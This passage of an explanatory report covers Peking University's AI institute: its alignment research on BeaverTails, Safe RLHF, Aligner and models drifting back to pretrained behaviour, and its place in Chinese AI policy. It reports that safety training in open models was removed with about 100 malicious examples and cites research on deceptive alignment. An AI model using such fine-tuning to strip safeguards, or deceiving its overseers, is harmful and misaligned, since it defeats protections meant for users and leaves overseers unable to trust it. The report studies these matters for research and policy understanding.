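Aligner's corrections also made some models worse. Llama2-70B-Chat, for example, became 6.6% less helpful on one set of safety questions. Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer takes fewer resources than using Aligner. With GPT-4, this self-criticism improved helpfulness more than Aligner did (26.56% against 17.47%) but improved harmlessness less (15.30% against 26.88%).

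Aligner requires more computation for every answer, because a second model has to process it. *Stream Aligner* (2025) corrects each sentence in turn rather than the whole answer at once, which reduces how much the correcting model has to do by itself. Neither version protects an open model from misuse, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the corrector. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can keep the corrector in place.

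### Whose judgement the results reflect

BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Aligner provide evidence that further training or correction can make small open models both more helpful and less harmful by the group's own standards. The group chose the harm categories and hired the annotators through a contractor. For Safe RLHF, candidate annotators had to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time, and about 70 of 200 passed. Annotators then labelled the training data and also judged the finished models. A low rate of harmful answers therefore means that the model learned the group's standard of harm.

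In the BeaverTails paper, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data. One of the dataset's 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which Dai and colleagues describe as covering discussions of divisive topics or political ideologies. People in Beijing, Berlin and Texas would disagree about when such a discussion becomes harmful. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses the Peking University group's reward and cost models as the ground truth in its experiments, so any bias in the labels used to train those models carries over into its results.

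The experiments are even less informative about the most capable AI agents. An agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look innocent, and a test of single answers wouldn't catch this. The group's later work comes somewhat closer to that problem. In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to check their own reasoning for deception and reported 43.8% less deceptive behaviour on average.

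In the abstract of his November 2024 talk in Hong Kong, HKUST's *Safe and Value Alignment Towards Large AI Models* (2024), Yang questions whether language models can truly be aligned and whether alignment makes them safer at all.

### Models that drift back

An earlier paper from his group, *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives one reason for doubt. It argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

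The theory treats training as data compression, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. Roughly,

(size of pretraining data) × (loss of fit to it) ≈ (size of alignment data) × (loss of fit to it).

Hypothetically, if the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

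The experiments are more important than the proof because the theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

In the first experiment, the group trained Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward) and earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward). Backward training produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). Ji and colleagues conclude that models resist alignment. But backward training could be easier simply because the later copy has already been trained on the data that shaped the earlier one, while the earlier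 copy hasn't been trained on the data that comes next.

The second experiment is more convincing. The group trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safety training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. The same happened when the group trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones, and it was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. Seven billion parameters is still small, so these results don't establish that the trend continues up to the largest models.

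This result suggests that safety gains from the group's earlier methods may not survive further training. Beaver-v3's rate of 2.45% applies only to the model as tested. Someone with a copy might undo much of the improvement by training it on a few hundred harmful examples. BeaverTails supplies such examples, since about 55% of its safety labels are "unsafe". Dai and colleagues had warned that someone might use their published data to train a model towards harm. More safety training of the same kind may not help, since the models with the most of it deteriorated fastest. The drift experiments used ordinary training on example answers, not Safe RLHF, so they can't show how quickly a Beaver model would revert. Aligner avoids the problem in the main model by leaving it unchanged, but its corrector is a fine-tuned language model and could drift with further training.

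In 2023, according to Concordia AI, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara removed the safety training from several open models with 100 malicious examples and one hour on a single graphics processor. Ji and colleagues later offered a possible explanation of why safety training could be removed so easily.

A newer explanation partly disagrees with theirs. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also find a rebound, but in their theory it works in both directions. In the simplest case the rebound force is

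−p·N₁ + (1 − p)·N₂,

where p is the probability that the model will behave safely, and N₁ and N₂ measure how narrowly its safe and unsafe answers concentrate on a few wordings. If N₁ and N₂ are equal, the force pushes a mostly safe model towards unsafe behaviour and a mostly unsafe model towards safe behaviour. Pretraining isn't the only resting point, then, and more varied safety data should weaken the rebound.

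Huang and colleagues also found that models which had lost their safe behaviour relearned it faster than they had first learned it. This helps a company whose model lost that behaviour by accident, but it doesn't stop an attacker, who has no reason to restore it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the Peking University account to prevent such accidents. It predicts that the training examples that differ most from what the aligned model would have produced cause the strongest reversion, so developers can screen their data for them.

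### Work on deployed models and the Shanghai centre

Yang's biographies credit him with work on larger models that other organisations built. The Berggruen Institute says he led alignment and open-source work for Baichuan 2, Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI models. HKUST repeats the alignment claim in its notice for the 2024 talk. The two biographies share much of their wording and probably both come from Yang, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

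Some circumstantial evidence makes the claim plausible. The Baichuan 2 technical report lists a Borong Zhang as an author, and a researcher of that name also co-wrote the alignment survey and *Aligner*, though they could be different people. Gao, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, co-wrote the survey, and Guo of HKUST has written at least two papers with Yang. These connections don't show what the group did to the models or how much safer the models became. Baichuan 2 was also one of the models whose safety training the 2023 team removed with 100 examples.

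The LLM Safety Alignment Center, in the Lin-gang area of Shanghai's free-trade zone, promotes this research to companies. Yang is its chief scientist. Peking University lists RICE, BeaverTails, Safe RLHF and Aligner among the achievements behind the centre, and credits Yang with more than 30 million yuan in funding from government bodies and joint laboratories with companies. It advertises uses in education, healthcare and finance, from personal tutoring to drug development and investment advice, but names no customers and gives no test results. The group's published experiments on these methods tested how models answer questions and did not show that a model is safe to use in a hospital or a bank.

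## The institute in Chinese AI policy and safety discussion

Peking University still uses the language of national service with which it announced the institute. Its 2021 feature on Zhu's undergraduate class, *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, opens with Xi Jinping urging universities to help make the country strong and prosperous. Chinese universities routinely write this way, so such statements are weak evidence of what the institute's members want the government to do. The members' own speeches and proposals are better evidence, although officials can invite a professor to speak, and even ask for advice, without following any of it.

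### The 2019 youth forum

The institute held its first forum for young researchers from 23 to 25 November 2019, and more than 300 people attended the opening. Huang Ru, then the institute's director, told them that basic science and interdisciplinary research could produce AI that serves people in a "controllable, sustainable and positive way", according to Peking University's *The First Youth Forum of Academy for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). She said such research was the only way to become more competitive in AI. She was describing a research goal and didn't propose any rules.

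The audience asked two guest speakers, Yang Xuejun of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science and the mathematician Xu Zongben, about AI safety. The university didn't publish their answers. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security". Since one of the speakers was a military scientist, the questions may have been about cyberattacks rather than about AI that escapes human control.

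### Zhu's "two bombs, one satellite" proposal

Zhu has a more direct route to officials. He is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that meets every March alongside the legislature. Its members can submit proposals but can't pass laws.

In March 2023 Zhu proposed that China treat general AI as the modern equivalent of "two bombs, one satellite", the state programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates a Chinese press report of the proposal. Zhu compared general AI to an "atomic bomb" in information technology and said that it would be an "ace in the hole" for China if the country developed it first. He expected it to disrupt the military, industry, the management of society and "cognitive confrontation", meaning contests over what people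 believe. He wanted the state to plan groups of research centres, companies and investment funds under Chinese control.

Zhu based his case on China's gap with the United States, which he warned could keep growing. Six months earlier, he said, many Chinese experts had thought general AI was unreachable, but then ChatGPT appeared. The press report cited Microsoft's investment of more than $3 billion in OpenAI, with another $10 billion to come, and more than $2 billion of American spending on university laboratories.

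The comparison with the bomb is a poor guide to planning. The engineers of the 1960s knew what they had to build and could confirm it with a test explosion, but researchers don't agree on what would count as general AI, and Zhu's own Tong Test has no pass mark. The comparison also encourages haste. If the first country to succeed gains a decisive advantage, every month spent on safety checks looks like a risk, and the translated report of Zhu's proposal includes no safety measures. Zhu thinks his type of agent would be easier to control than a language model, so he may have seen no conflict between speed and safety, but he didn't make that argument in the proposal.

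The press report identified Zhu as a CPPCC member and director of BIGAI but did not mention his university post. The proposal is therefore evidence of what the institute's dean believes, but not of a position the institute took.

### What the government did afterwards

Beijing's city government issued a policy on general AI in May 2023, two months after Zhu's proposal, and Shanghai, Guangdong and Anhui later issued policies on general AI or large models, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Beijing might well have acted without Zhu, because ChatGPT had alarmed many other people too. At the same March meetings, the founder of the security company 360 and the president of the speech-recognition company iFlytek both asked the state to support large models.

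There is little sign that the national government took up Zhu's plan. The premier's annual work report for 2024 promoted applications of AI but didn't mention general AI, large models or basic AI research. The 2025 report added "large models" and "embodied AI", meaning AI with a body, such as a robot (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*). Embodied AI fits Zhu's theory, but he thinks China relies too much on large models.

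Officials have given more support to Zhu's own projects. According to a brochure shared by Peking University and BIGAI, he started a national training plan for general AI in 2023 with the Education Ministry's support, and Beijing's 2024 work report mentioned Tongtong, his simulated child. The brochure also lists the national key laboratory that the university shares with BIGAI, but the laboratory won approval before the March 2023 proposal. Zhu may have lobbied for such support earlier, since CSET reports that he drew the "two bombs, one satellite" comparison for "high-level state bodies".

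The training plan is the best example of officials adopting something Zhu wanted. It is much smaller than a national mobilisation, and it concerns education rather than safety.

Zhu still has access to officials. In January 2026 he spoke at an Education Ministry meeting about what it means to be human in an age of intelligent machines, and in April he lectured on general AI to Russia's visiting minister of science and higher education. Both events are in a Peking University news list, which doesn't show whether either ministry acted on what he said.

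### Zhu's case against the American account of AI

On 11 January 2025 Zhu spoke at a New Year forum at the university, and this time the press identified him as the institute's dean. He told Yuan that competition over general AI is also a struggle to control the narrative. In his view, Americans present data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't overcome. As a result, he said, companies elsewhere lose confidence and invest less, while international capital flows to the United States and pays for more research there. He said this widens the gap, which makes the American claim look true.

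Zhu wanted China to break this cycle with its own theories and research. He quoted a military maxim associated with Mao Zedong, which the translator renders as "you do you, and I'll do me". He also criticised Chinese companies for the "battle of the hundred models" in 2023, when they rushed out imitations of one another's products and, he thought, wasted a lot of money.

The cycle is plausible, since investors' expectations affect how much companies can spend. But Zhu gave no estimate of how much of the gap comes from lost confidence and how much from a shortage of advanced chips. He also has an interest in the answer, because BIGAI would benefit if the state funded alternatives to large language models.

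Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which shook financial markets and showed that Chinese models could compete globally (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). R1 supports Zhu's claim that the barriers were lower than many people believed, but not his preferred alternative, because it is a large language model, the kind of system he considers insufficient. Within weeks DeepSeek's chief executive had met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi, and R1 had given the country's leaders the confidence in Chinese AI that Zhu hoped for.

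### Zhang Ping and the law

Zhang Ping, the safety and governance centre's director, gave a lecture in Shanghai, probably in April 2025, as part of a series for local residents. Nearly 300 people attended, and the online broadcast drew more than 3,000 views. According to Peking University, she compared how China, the European Union and the United States govern AI, explained how ethics reviews work, and argued that rapid technical change has to go together with ethical governance suited to a society's economy and culture.

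Zhang's most specific recommendation was about open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change under the terms of a licence. She wanted China to write a system of licences that fits its own law, so that foreign terms wouldn't endanger its technological security. Although she headed a safety centre, this proposal dealt with dependence on other countries rather than the threats to human existence that she had mentioned earlier in the evening.

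The Chinese government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, which gave legal scholars an opportunity to influence policy, and academics began to write their own drafts. Concordia AI's 2024 report describes two, one from a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one from a group under Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law. Staff from the legislature's legal commission, the internet regulator and two ministries attended a meeting on Zhang Linghan's draft. Searches found no similar meeting about a proposal by Zhang Ping, though she may have commented on either draft.

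Even the scholars with that kind of access haven't yet seen an AI law passed. In March 2025 the legislature's standing committee promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and in October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* was still reporting on experts' draft laws.

The institute co-hosted a roundtable on AI governance on 9 November 2025 with Peking University's social sciences office and its base for cultural exchange with other countries. The investment firm Qiming Venture Partners supported the event. A university notice lists two one-hour discussions in English. In the first, participants would compare Chinese and foreign ways of governing AI and discuss why countries find it hard to cooperate. In the second, they would discuss how to combine a minimum standard of safety with room for innovation, and which uses of AI create the most urgent risks.

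The organisers published these questions before the event, and searches found no account of the answers. The notice doesn't name any speakers, and registration was mainly for the university's staff and students. The roundtable shows that the institute was willing to publicly associate itself with a discussion of safety, but there is no evidence that it produced advice for the government.

### The national safety association

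The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The British and American institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, while CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions. It launched in Paris in February 2025 with eight founding members, including Peking University, Tsinghua University, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

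The membership lists include Peking University as a whole, not its AI institute. Tsinghua clearly runs the association. It supplies the address and telephone number, and three of the four people Singer and colleagues profile as the association's builders work there. The fourth, Zeng Yi, is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. At the launch, the association's website listed ten experts without explaining their roles, so even if one were a Peking University professor, that wouldn't prove the institute had joined.

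A closed discussion that CnAISDA held in Shanghai in July 2026, on testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure, gives the same impression. Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua, and the named speakers came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people took part, so researchers from Peking University may have attended. Membership in CnAISDA needn't involve much work in any case. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research teams or budget of the association's own.

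### The Beijing laboratory and the World Internet Conference

Peking University also helped found the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which the city unveiled on 29 March 2025. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems aligned when they are much more capable than the people supervising them. The laboratory has more than 50 researchers, and its plans include testing safety methods on advanced models (Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*).

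The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, and SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) names Zeng as its founding director. The deputy director, Liu Chao, comes from Beijing Normal University, the third partner. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* introduces its own team but nobody from Peking University. Yang Yaodong's research would make him a natural choice to represent Peking University, but that is a guess. Other groups at Peking University also work on AI safety, so its part in the laboratory may not involve the institute.

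Yang has a much clearer role at the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation founded in 2022 that runs a programme on AI safety and governance. The conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025) lists Yang among twelve invited experts and gives his posts at both the institute and its safety centre. In November 2025 the programme published a report proposing that the United Nations take the central role in managing risks from advanced AI (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). Zeng led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

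The World Internet Conference (2026) reports that unnamed experts from Peking University also discussed the outline of the programme's next report. The institute therefore has a recognised adviser in an international safety project, although it isn't known which of the recommendations, if any, came from Yang.

### How outsiders rate the safety research

The institute does better in outside counts of research papers. For its 2024 report, Concordia AI collected papers on the safety of advanced AI that had substantial Chinese authorship and appeared between April 2023 and May 2024. It counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on three or more papers.

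Eleven groups in China qualified for Concordia AI's list, including one made up of Yang's laboratory and the institute's safety centre. It was apparently also on the previous list, from October 2023, since it isn't among the four groups that Concordia AI added. The earlier list had thirteen groups but less strict entry criteria. Yang's group was also one of eight with a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2% of the field by citations. Concordia AI highlighted his papers on the social side of alignment and on using a smaller model to correct a model's answers.

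This is good evidence that Yang's group was among the more active in China. It is weaker evidence that the research was good, because three papers are enough to qualify regardless of how well their methods work, and the awards could be for work on other subjects. Concordia AI acknowledged this limitation, calling its measures of researchers' standing "incomplete and lagging". It also left out safety research on smaller models, which could have excluded groups that would otherwise qualify. Three of its people helped write the Peking University group's survey of alignment, so it is not fully independent of the group.

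The field was also growing quickly. Chinese researchers published nearly 15 such papers a month in the last six months that Concordia AI studied, up from 6 a month in the previous seven. A 2024 ranking is therefore a poor guide to the institute's present standing. Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026.

A second review, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (October 2024), examined which Chinese organisations test models, set standards and cooperate with other countries, as a government safety institute does. Elmgren and Guest recommended five to foreign governments as the most promising partners. None was at Peking University, but the five included Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, so a university body could qualify if it had the right connections and did the right work. BAAI was also on the list, partly because senior figures such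 as Huang Tiejun had spoken about extreme risks. Huang had also been a vice dean of Peking University's institute, but Elmgren and Guest credited his statements to BAAI.

### Alignment in Chinese policy

Yang's group could have influenced policy through its papers alone. Its alignment survey came out on 30 October 2023. The next month, a think tank under China's industry ministry recommended RLHF for aligning large models with human values. In the following months, the National Natural Science Foundation invited applications for its first value alignment projects, with about 3 million yuan available, and at least one of the two draft AI laws written by scholars included a provision on aligning general AI with human values.

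Chinese officials could have learned about alignment from many places besides the survey, although the dates fit. American companies had made RLHF famous before the survey appeared, and ChatGPT's developers had used the method. Singer and colleagues mention "comprehensive surveys" of alignment as a sign that Chinese scientists were taking the subject more seriously. The Peking University paper fits that description. Singer and colleagues treat such research as part of the background to CnAISDA, but credit the association's founding to a small group of well-connected people, most of them at Tsinghua.
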